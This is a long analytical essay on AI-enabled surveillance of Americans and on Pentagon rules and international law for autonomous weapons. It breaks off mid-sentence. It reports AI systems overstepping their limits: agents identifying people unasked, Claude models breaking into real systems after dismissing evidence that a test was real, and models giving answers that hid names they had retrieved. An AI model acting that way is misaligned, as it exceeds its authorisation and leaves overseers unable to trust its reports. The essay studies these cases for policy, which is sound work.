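Success rates also depend heavily on whom researchers try to identify. Anthropic published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about using AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. When Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried all 1,250 interviews, only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent, held up in repeated runs. They then generated 822 artificial interviews from web pages about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and the best systems identified the people behind 47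 to 48 percent of them. The smaller model they used on the real interviews may explain part of the gap, but differences between the people probably explain most of it. Across all the systems, the average rate of confident, correct identification was 51 percent for professors and 6 percent for actors, and most Americans, unlike professors, have no list of publications for an agent to find.

The models are improving quickly, however. On 143 of the artificial interviews, each already solved by at least one system, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 named 42 percent of the subjects, while GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 named 95 percent.

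Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known test that matches anonymous Netflix ratings to people in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. With the sparsest data, their AI agents recovered 79.2 percent of identities, against 56.0 percent for an older statistical method. In other tests, the agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked. This supports Anthropic's worry about Claude collecting more than the user intended. It also points to a possible gap in OpenAI's contract, which bars "deliberate" tracking and may not cover an identification that no official requested.

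### Inferring what people never said

Amodei told CBS News that the government could build profiles that include political affiliation. A model can often infer a person's affiliation from what they write about other subjects. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the comments of about 2,000 Reddit users. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, it scored 0.80 using only comments outside political forums. The researchers picked users whose comments were popular in a Republican or a Democratic forum, so the test left out the many people whose politics are hard to classify.

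AI can infer personal traits from the advertisements people are shown, even if they write nothing themselves. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, used the advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. From these alone, a model inferred traits such as education, employment and party preference at least as well as human judges did, at 1/223 of the cost. Neither the model nor the judges were very accurate, so the saving is more impressive than the accuracy.

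In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system that collects a person's posts and writes a profile. It inferred an average of 86 facts about each of 250 very active Reddit users, and more than half were sensitive, such as health problems or family troubles. The researchers had no verified information about these users, so they could check only whether the posts supported the inferences. They also found that people who revealed the most sensitive facts tended to reveal less about their identity, which gives them some protection.

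In a test on Twitter users, AI produced a profile in 30 seconds for $0.59, while a human would need about an hour. At those rates, profiling 340 million Americans would occupy 170,000 analysts for a full year, or cost about $200 million with AI. Neither figure is a forecast, because most Americans don't post enough for this to work, but the number of analysts gives some idea of how much the labor required used to limit profiling.

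### The cost of reading every camera

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of having a model process the images from every security camera in the United States. Companies charge for model use by the token, a small unit of text or image. His inputs give the following total for a year.

| Step | Patel's input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frames from one camera | One every 10 seconds | 3,153,600 |
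| Tokens for one camera | 1,000 a frame | About 3.15 billion |
| Cost of one camera | $0.10 per million tokens | About $315 |
| Cost of all cameras | 100 million cameras | About $31.5 billion |

Patel rounds this to $30 billion, or roughly $90 for each American. He expects a given level of AI ability to become ten times cheaper every year, which would cut the unrounded total to $3.15 billion after one year, $315 million after two, and about $3 million by 2030.

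The total cost is proportional to each input. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *i want the deal that the us government got*, quotes a court brief by employees of OpenAI and Google that counted about 70 million cameras in 2018. Using that count would reduce the first year's cost to $22 billion. A person walking briskly covers about 14 metres in the ten seconds between frames and could cross the picture unseen. At one frame a second, the cost would rise to $315 billion with the original camera count.

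Patel's price covers the model's input but not the descriptions it generates for each frame. A larger omission is the cost of getting the footage, since many cameras belong to shops and landlords, and an agency would have to buy, request or compel the footage from each owner. The agency would also need face recognition, because a description such as "woman in a red coat" doesn't identify anyone by name. Simple software could reduce the cost by discarding frames in which nothing moves. The estimate is a reasonable guide to the price of processing the images, but a surveillance programme would cost a good deal more.

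### From experiments to government use

None of these experiments involved a government agency. An agency might do better than the researchers, because it can check guesses against passport and tax records where the law allows. It might also do worse, because a file on a whole city includes many people with little presence online.

There is little public evidence that any American agency uses these models to profile people in bulk. Agencies have bought the data and the Department has the models, but nobody has published proof that officials combine the two to study Americans at large. Amodei said he had seen no evidence of it, but this counts for little because Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude. In *The Situation*, his column for the national-security law site Lawfare, Wittes (2026) says the surveillance restriction "presumably" blocks some current tasks, but he doesn't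 name one.

### The case for the present rules

Defenders of the present rules can argue that repeating a lawful act many times does not make it unlawful, and that it would be strange to forbid a lawful method because it had become efficient. For example, an officer may stand on a public street and note who walks past, and nobody on that street loses more privacy if she does the same on a thousand other streets.

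This answer is weak when the observations concern one person, because *Carpenter* already treats a week of someone's movements as more than a series of separate observations. In a 1989 public-records case, the Supreme Court also let the FBI withhold a man's criminal record, even though its entries were public in scattered courthouses. The Court thought a compiled record threatened privacy more than files in "practical obscurity". Lermen and colleagues use the same phrase for the protection they believe pseudonymous users have lost.

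The argument is much stronger when an agency learns one small fact about each of a million people, such as whether they went to a rally. The mosaic theory protects a person from a detailed picture of her life, and one such fact doesn't provide that. The harm is mostly to politics, since people may stay away from rallies if they think the government keeps a list of who attends. A legislature can weigh that harm more easily than a court hearing one person's complaint.

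Another reply is that Congress could let agencies keep buying data but restrict how they use it. The Cato Institute recommends rules that would stop one agency from using data another had collected for a legitimate purpose for something unrelated, though it also wants to stop agencies from getting data through brokers. Limits on use would address Emil Michael's concern about losing useful data. But the sufficiency claim depends on limits that already exist, and for purchased data those are mostly the agencies' own procedures.

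AI analysis may also be easier to supervise than human analysis, because a system can record every question an analyst asks a model and every page the model retrieves, while nobody can inspect an analyst's thoughts as she reads a file. Wen and Li used such records to trace how models arrived at a name. When they instructed the models to protect privacy, average accuracy fell from 75 to 22 percent. Yet in 37 percent of the cases where a model gave no name, it had already retrieved the right one, which an inspector who read only the answers would have missed.

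Logging is an advantage if someone independent reads the logs, but Anthropic could not read Claude Gov's. Logs can also be hard to interpret. Lermen and colleagues' method consists of ordinary summarising, searching and ranking, so they doubt that AI companies can reliably detect its misuse. An inspector reading the logs would face the same difficulty.

### How to word the restriction

Someone can accept all of Amodei's argument and still think that Anthropic's restriction was a poor remedy. Wittes supports the company's lawsuit and is glad that it drew lines, but he thinks the term "mass surveillance" is unclear and too broad. Cameras at the Pentagon's doors that compare every visitor's face with pictures of known terrorists are legal, but they are also mass surveillance in a sense. He asks whether the ban, if it extends to analysis, stops the military from studying vaccination records or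 a dataset showing where Americans live in an area it is thinking of bombing.

He considers tying the phrase to existing law. A ban on unlawful surveillance would be redundant. A rule allowing communications to be intercepted only where Congress has authorised it would permit collection under Section 702 and exclude it under Executive Order 12333, but it would not cover medical records and DNA databases. He would instead limit the ban to covert, bulk acquisition of data on Americans without a warrant or other legal process, whatever the type of data. Claude could still analyse anything the government had lawfully acquired.

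Wittes's version is clearer, and it would spare the vaccination records. But it would allow the case that worried Amodei most, in which an agency buys location records from a broker itself and needs Claude only to make sense of them.

A narrower ban on analysis might work better. It could forbid officials from using a model to identify or profile people in the United States from bulk data without a specific reason to suspect them. The military could then study vaccination rates or map where civilians live, because neither requires singling anyone out. Officials could also search for a known suspect. The hard case would be a bombing with no suspect, where investigators want a model to go through everybody's movements to find one.

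## Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons

Almost all the specific American rules on autonomous weapons are in one policy document, Directive 3000.09, whereas surveillance law comes from the Constitution and several statutes. Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the version of 25 January 2023. When officials answer worries about AI weapons by pointing to existing rules, they mostly mean this directive.

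The directive sets a procedure for building autonomous weapons and does not ban them. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). This approach is not unusual, since aviation regulators also certify designs rather than ban types of aircraft. But the directive does not prove that a person will decide on every attack.

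### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon autonomous if it can pick its own targets and attack them after someone activates it. If a person can watch and stop such a weapon, it is "operator-supervised" but still autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets that an operator has chosen, though its software can find candidates, rank them, time the shot and steer the missile.

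Public debate usually uses two phrases that the directive does not. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire until someone approves the target, and "on the loop" if it fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the 2012 version used neither phrase.

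Whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on how precisely the operator specifies the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a particular model of tank does not. If an officer sends a missile after a tank column on a coast road, the missile is semi-autonomous, even if its own sensor picks out the vehicles. The same missile is autonomous if she sends it to search a valley for any tank of a given model.

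A weapon's classification also depends on how the Department intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Commanders need approval to use such a weapon autonomously, but only an order or a software setting prevents them from doing so without it.

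Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that people still apply the definition to the drone or missile, even though the decision to strike is moving into software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to many weapons. They want the directive to cover that software explicitly. The current text is unclear because it covers weapon systems that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" but excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and a contractor could argue that a targeting program on a server is excluded. This ambiguity matters for language models because they are far more likely to run on such a server than inside a missile.

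The directive also excludes mines, unarmed vehicles and all cyber capabilities. Horowitz explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies govern cyber operations, so the Department saw no need to include them in the directive. The cyber exclusion was easier to defend before frontier models became good at breaking into computers. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare did not fill this gap either, since its policy for military users permitted offensive cyber operations.

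### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines 17 terms, but it does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The rule covers what a weapon's design allows, and either a commander or an operator can exercise the judgment. A commander may therefore do so hours before the weapon fires, by deciding to release it in a certain area, for a certain time, against a certain kind of target. Other provisions add more specific requirements. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Operators must have training and controls they can readily understand. Everyone who authorises or operates the weapon must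 take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

Leaving "appropriate" undefined is defensible, because a gun that shoots down incoming rockets needs much less human attention per shot than a drone over a market. A single rule for both would be either useless or dangerous. Requiring a person to approve every shot would also outlaw defensive weapons that navies have used for decades. But the text sets no minimums, though it could have, such as requiring a person's approval before any attack on people.

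OpenAI's ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where existing rules require human control. The directive allows human judgment to end when someone switches the weapon on, so a Department lawyer could reasonably conclude that the directive never triggers the ban.

### The senior reviews, the exemptions and the waiver

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, limits attacks in time and area, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and makes failures unlikely. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

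The weapon needs a second approval before the military fields it, for which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary. By then the developers must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. Lawyers must also have completed their review. A later version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially.

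These requirements are demanding as written, but every reviewer works for the Department. One of them, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Anthropic and told the company that its limits on autonomy were unworkable. He also has to decide whether each new autonomous weapon is fit to develop. He may review them conscientiously, but he is not an outside check.

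Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Department intends them to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that protect staffed installations, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks by hitting materiel, meaning equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that hit materiel to protect deployed drones and other uncrewed craft
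- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, as a jammer does

These weapons must still meet the standard on human judgment and go through testing and a legal review.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for any other weapon in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. This waiver does not cover the separate rules on testing and human judgment. However, the board that Hegseth created in January can waive any requirement not set by statute, which includes every requirement in the directive.

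It is hard to tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service could not identify any weapon that had been through it. A Defense Department spokesperson later told DefenseScoop (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023) that the Department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The public record is consistent with the review having deterred developers from proposing reckless weapons, but also with the exemptions having covered everything they wanted to build.

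### A swarm at night

Michael used two hypothetical attacks to argue for autonomy. In one, a swarm of drones attacks a base at night. If 60 drones arrive within two minutes, an operator who must approve each shot has two seconds per drone, which is too little time to do more than press a button. An autonomous laser or gun could save the people on the base.

The directive allows a human-supervised weapon to defend a staffed base by shooting at drones. This use falls under the exemption for local defense, so it needs no senior review. The base commander exercises judgment beforehand by deciding where the weapon may fire, what it may fire at, and when to turn it on. An operator watches the weapon and can shut it off.

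The exemption's limits seem sensible. It would no longer apply if the weapon traced the swarm's radio signals and killed the pilots, because the weapon would then be attacking people. But "materiel" includes aircraft with crews, so exempt weapons can still kill people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defense systems classified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen, although human crews were on duty. A supervisor who has seconds to overrule a machine, and who may die if overruling it is a mistake, will usually let it fire.

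Hegseth has meanwhile tried to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The need is real, but faster approval leaves less time to find faults like the Patriot's.

### Ninety seconds to stop a missile

Michael's other example is a barrage of hypersonic missiles 90 seconds from impact. If radar needs 30 seconds to confirm the track and an interceptor needs 40 to reach the missile, 20 seconds remain for a decision. One officer could perhaps approve the defense as a whole in that time, but nobody could assess a dozen missiles one by one. Michael is right that a rule requiring approval for each shot would be foolish here.

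The exemption for local defense covers such a system if it protects a base or a ship, even if the interceptor is somewhere else. It fits less well when the missiles are heading for a city like Chicago, which is not obviously an "installation", and defending a continent from a satellite is hardly "local defense". That system would probably need the senior reviews. Officials would conduct them years before any attack, though, and once they had approved the system, it could fire without further permission.

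So neither of Michael's examples shows that the directive is too strict, and they do little to show that the military needs a language model to fire weapons. An interceptor works from radar tracks and the physics of flight, which narrow software can handle faster and more predictably than a model that generates text. A frontier model might help design the defense or coordinate its parts, but it would be a poor choice for controlling the interceptor in the last 20 seconds.

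Jamming is perhaps a better argument for autonomy than either of Michael's. Most drones need a radio link to a pilot and are useless if an enemy cuts it. Bondar and Mande report that a single strike by a small drone in Ukraine can take three to six people to carry out, and that no army has yet fielded a drone that does everything by itself. They think Russia has come closest. If Russian drones become able to find and attack targets without a link while American drones cannot, American soldiers will suffer for it.

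### Choosing people in a city

If a commander wants drones to hunt for gunmen in a city of half a million people, the directive treats her plan differently depending on how she describes the target.

She could load a photograph of one militant leader and order the drones to strike him. Because an operator would have selected an individual target, the Department could call the weapon semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. Yet most of the danger comes from the face recognition. If the software wrongly matches one face in 100,000, a search of the whole city will produce about five wrong matches. A careful lawyer might object to calling the weapon semi-autonomous, because the definition of a homing weapon relies on procedures to keep everyone but the chosen target out of the sensor's view, which is nearly impossible in a crowded street.

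If she instead tells the drones to attack any man carrying a rifle, the weapon is autonomous because she has named a class of targets. It would need both senior approvals. The directive would let the officials grant them, but only after considering that the man may be a policeman, a shopkeeper guarding his door or a fighter trying to surrender, and after their lawyers had examined the law of war.

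She could also have software produce a list of suspected fighters for an officer to approve. This is also semi-autonomous, because the officer makes the final selection. The directive sets no minimum time for his decision and does not specify what evidence he must see. At 300 names an hour, he has 12 seconds for each, so he can do little to check them before approving them.

The Pentagon's standard for human judgment works quite well where the targets are objects and the area is small. In a city, where a mistake can kill a bystander, officials would have to decide what level of judgment is "appropriate" with very little guidance from the policy's text.

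### The update that Trump ordered

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in March that Hegseth's January memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. That seems wrong, at least formally. OpenAI's contract, signed seven weeks after the memo, cites the directive, and President Trump ordered an update to the policy in June, which he probably would not have done if it no longer applied.

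He gave that order on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Hegseth had 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and he must review it every year. The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI and rigorous testing, and it holds commanders accountable. It also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It doesn't tell Hegseth whether to keep the standard on human judgment.

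No new version seems to have become public by early December. The Department may be late, or it may have issued one without releasing it. The date matters to OpenAI because its contract names the 2023 text.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, objected to the 90-day deadline in a letter to Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent weapons from firing on American troops. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country to make the ally expel American forces. On this argument, careful testing protects military power as well as civilians.

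Yearly reviews make sense for a technology that changes this fast, and they partly address the complaint that rules cannot keep up. But they also give each defense secretary a regular chance to loosen the rules.

Congress has mostly required the Department to provide information. The fiscal 2024 defense authorization act requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the autonomous weapons the Department approves and deploys. These requirements make it harder to hide a change from Congress, but they don't let Congress block one. A Senate panel has since approved binding rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

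An older statute bars the Department from putting a major weapon into full production before operational testing is complete, but it covers expensive programmes, and many small drones cost too little to qualify. The directive requires testing regardless of what a weapon costs or how the Department buys it. For cheap weapons, the directive is therefore stricter than the statute, though it is also easier to change.

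### Why language models might be unreliable in weapons

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because he thought present models were too unreliable to be trusted with the decision to fire. A fair test would compare a model with the soldier it replaces, who may be 19 years old, tired and frightened. Trump's memorandum claims that AI can make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians, which is very likely true for some tasks.

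Models, however, fail in ways that soldiers mostly don't. Unlike a thousand soldiers, a thousand drones running the same model may all make the same mistake at once. An enemy who discovers a pattern of paint or a phrase that fools one drone can use it on all of them. A model can also do very well in familiar conditions and badly in others. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, against about 60 percent for the image-recognition software in Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system. In snow, the software's score fell below 30 percent. Maven's software was not a language model and has surely improved since, but the drop shows that a good average score may reveal little about how a model will perform on the next battlefield.

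The evidence on language models is more about strategy than about recognising targets. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. This is alarming, but it is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons than it seems. Nobody in the dispute proposed giving Claude nuclear weapons, and a model may escalate freely because it recognises that it is playing a game. No officers played the same crises, so the study also can't show whether people would have been more cautious.

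Mistaking a real situation for a game would be worse. In its September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation and broke into real outside systems that a misconfiguration had let them reach. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

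None of this measures how often a current model in an actual weapon would choose the wrong target. The people best placed to find out probably work on classified programmes. Amodei's claim is plausible, and his company knows its models well, but the public evidence for it is indirect.

### Whether testing can catch the faults

The Department could reasonably reply that it tests weapons to find such faults. The directive requires realistic trials against enemies who adapt, analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", and new tests after software changes. Anthropic's incidents support this reply a little, since they happened during tests and led to an investigation.

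Testing works well when engineers can list the situations a weapon will meet. For an interceptor, they can vary the incoming missile's speed, height, angle and decoys, and cover most of what matters. They can't make a complete list for a general-purpose model, which takes in text and images of any kind. The directive's language fits the interceptor better because it has testers look for new "operating states" and check how a system moves from one to another. That suits conventional software but is hard to apply to a model with billions of parameters.

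The amount of testing required is also a problem. If a weapon makes no fatal mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of such mistakes is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that it attacks the wrong target less than once in 10,000 engagements, they need about 30,000 trials without an error. Most of these would have to be simulations, and the result holds only if the simulations resemble combat and the model behaves the same way in both. Anthropic's incidents are a reason to doubt the second condition.

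A new model needs new tests. Hegseth wants frontier models in service within 30 days of their public release. That may be fine for office work, but running 30,000 trials of a weapon in that time would mean a thousand a day, with no time left to correct any problems they reveal. A new model could also count as a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, which would require both senior reviews again.

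The Department's best answer is to test the weapon rather than the model. The directive already requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses", and a designer can give a general-purpose model a narrow job. For instance, the model might only sort radar tracks into three classes, while ordinary software stops the weapon from firing outside a set area whatever the model's output. Testers can examine a system like that, but not a model that must judge who is a fighter in a city, because the designer is then relying on the model's general judgment. So testing could probably support some uses of language models in weapons within a few years, and Amodei himself did not rule them out, but they are mostly the uses that worry people least.

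The directive gives much of the independent checking to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets standards for realistic trials and approves the test plans of major programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the office from 94 people to about 45. The military services run most tests themselves, so the cuts did not end testing, but they weakened oversight by people outside the service that wants the weapon.

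By contrast, the Pentagon wants to spend far more on autonomous weapons. Bondar and Mande write that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, its main office for such weapons, began in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the fiscal 2027 request was roughly $54 billion, or 240 times as much. Hegseth also plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Trump's June memorandum did call for an AI test range and standard methods for testing models, which would help if the Department finds the staff to use them.

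Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, reports that Hegseth wants to test weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. Ukraine has shown how quickly designers learn that way. But the directive requires the final senior review before "fielding", which it defines as putting a weapon into operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". A weapon that fires at real enemies is in operational use, so on a plain reading the review must come first. But an official could call the same deployment an experiment and delay the review until after the weapon had killed someone.

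## Whether the existing law of war is enough for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 requires American commanders to follow the law of war, which would bind them even if Hegseth cancelled the directive. Several governments conclude that the world needs no treaty on autonomous weapons because the law of war already covers every weapon an army can build. This is the international version of the sufficiency claim. Hardly anyone disputes that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, reaffirmed this in 2019, but they disagree about what the law requires.

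### Governments that see no need for a treaty

Russia makes the argument most plainly. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automated transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate said that international law fully applies to weapons that use AI. He said "We do not see any convincing arguments" for further bans or restrictions, and added that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. He agreed that humans must control these weapons but thought the methods of control "should be left up to states to decide", so this too is a claim about authority, in this case the authority of each government acting alone.

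The United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The legal reasoning, set out in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, is that the rules on attacks place obligations on people, not weapons, so the question is always whether a commander can use a given weapon lawfully.

Britain argued for years that the law of war was already sufficient. Its delegate was more guarded in September, calling the Convention "uniquely suited to advancing work" on these weapons without saying whether the work should end in binding rules. India has called a binding treaty premature. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) lists Israel, Russia and the United States among the treaty's opponents in November. All five countries build advanced weapons and might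 have to give some up, so they have a stake in the outcome, but their argument could still be right.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The argument relies mainly on three rules, which bind all states as custom whatever treaties they have signed.

Under the principle of distinction, a force may attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The principle also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack if they learn it would be unlawful.

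The law also bans weapons that users cannot aim at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war and has campaigned for a treaty, reads this ban broadly. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that if users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, using it is "tantamount to blind firing" and therefore already illegal.

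If that is correct, existing law may be stricter than the Pentagon's own policy. A drone that relied on a large language model to tell fighters from bystanders might be unlawful however well it tested, because nobody can fully explain such a model's output. A Department lawyer would probably reply that commanders can't explain a soldier's brain either, and that the law requires only that a weapon be reliable enough to aim. No court has decided between these readings, so a defender of existing law can fairly say only that it might rule out the worst weapons.

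### Judging a strike in advance

Suppose an officer sends a drone to search a valley for three hours and destroy enemy transport. When she launches it, a civilian bus is a lawful target because it is carrying soldiers to the front. Two hours later the soldiers have got off and the bus is taking families the other way, but the drone's sensors don't detect the difference.

She would have picked this bus at a particular moment if she were using a guided missile, but with the drone she has picked only a kind of vehicle, without knowing which one it will hit or when. The ICRC concludes that before she launches, she must judge every possible strike across the valley during the full three hours, allowing for any change she could reasonably foresee. She can do this only if she keeps the area small and the time short, or sends the drone after targets that remain military, such as radars and tanks.

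States have not agreed whether, under the proportionality rule, a drone flight that hits several targets is one attack or many. Suppose a drone is likely to hit one headquarters and seven half-empty trucks near houses. If the whole flight is one attack, the value of the headquarters might outweigh the harm to people around the trucks, but if each strike is a separate attack, most of the truck strikes may be illegal. The ICRC treats each target as a separate attack and lets a commander consider the strikes together only when they serve one aim, such as taking apart an air-defense system.

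The duty to call off an attack is also hard to meet if nobody is watching. The ICRC thinks that instructions given beforehand are not enough by themselves, and that the rule on precautions may sometimes require a commander to use an ordinary weapon because a person could still stop it.

Treaty opponents can answer that soldiers have long fired at things they could not see. A gunner shells a crossroads ten miles away, and a cruise missile may fly for an hour while people walk into the building it is heading for. The law judges a commander by what she could reasonably have expected when she gave the order, and the same test can apply when she launches an autonomous drone. This is a good reply for a short flight over open sea, where there is little to foresee. It gets weaker as the mission grows longer and covers more streets, because the commander is then guessing about thousands of possible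 encounters. The rules still apply to her, but it isn't clear how anyone could honestly say she had followed them.

### Article 36 and the review of new weapons

Governments that oppose a treaty often cite legal reviews as the safeguard against unlawful weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reminded delegates in March that these reviews are a legal obligation.

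Article 36 binds only parties to the Protocol. Of the five governments making this argument, Britain and Russia are parties, the United States signed without ratifying, and India and Israel never joined. The United States reviews its weapons anyway, but only as a matter of policy.

Article 36 does not require a state to publish its findings, and most states keep them secret. They have a decent reason, since a review that described how a weapon recognises a tank would help an enemy disguise its tanks. But a government could publish how it conducts reviews, or how many weapons it has rejected, without revealing such details. For now, an outsider usually cannot tell whether a review was careful or whether it happened at all.

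Reviewers also apply their own government's reading of the law. If Austria thinks a weapon must be explainable and Russia thinks it need only be accurate, the same drone can fail a review in Vienna and pass one in Moscow, even if both sets of lawyers act in good faith. Austria's delegate warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

Machine learning makes the reviewer's job harder still. According to the ICRC, a state must review a weapon again whenever a software change affects how it selects or attacks targets, so frequent model updates would burden lawyers as well as testers. The ICRC believes a rigorous review should already impose many of the limits it is asking for, but does not accept reviews as a substitute for internationally agreed limits.

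### Who answers for a mistake

Critics of autonomous weapons also fear an accountability gap, in which a machine does something that would be a war crime if a person did it, and nobody can be punished. Suppose a drone mistakes an ambulance for an armoured car and kills four people. The drone can't be put on trial, and the officer who launched it had read good test results and expected it to hit armoured cars. The programmers never saw the battlefield, and perhaps no single line of their code was at fault.

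Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, and war crimes often require intent. The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their troops' crimes. It is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime.

The usual reply is that the commander who deploys a weapon answers for it. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, argues that today's systems are still tools that somebody chose to switch on, and that this person is a better candidate for blame than the tool. It concedes that the reply is less convincing when the machine acts unpredictably, because blaming the person who launched it may then be unfair.

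One partial answer to that concession is that an officer who releases a weapon knowing she can't predict it is to blame for that choice, like someone who fires a rifle into fog. But this is recklessness, and a prosecutor who has to prove intent may still lose. The argument also doesn't cover an officer who trusted test results that were honestly reported but turned out to be wrong.

The gap in criminal accountability existed before autonomous weapons did. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members. Although people had chosen the target and fired, it brought no criminal charges, because its investigators found that the crew had not known they were firing at a hospital. Defenders of present law can say that machines would add little to an old problem. Critics can say that machines would let people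 claim ignorance far more often, and they are probably right if one officer comes to supervise a thousand drones, which is close to what Amodei worried about.

A state remains responsible for what its armed forces do even when no individual is guilty, so it may owe compensation. Machines could also make some investigations easier. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. With a drone, investigators could check its log instead of relying on a comrade's report, though the army that owns the log may decline to release it.

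### The gaps that treaty supporters name

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that existing law restricts autonomous weapons, and it says that its proposals are grounded in that law. It argues that a treaty would still be useful because states disagree about what the law requires, and a treaty would settle the disagreement. In some places it also wants to go further than existing law. The question of why to prohibit something that is already illegal also arose when the Department refused to promise Anthropic that it would not do something illegal.

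In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president jointly called for two bans, as JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported. One would cover weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, and the other weapons that target people. The same month, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) named two particular gaps in the text that states were then drafting:

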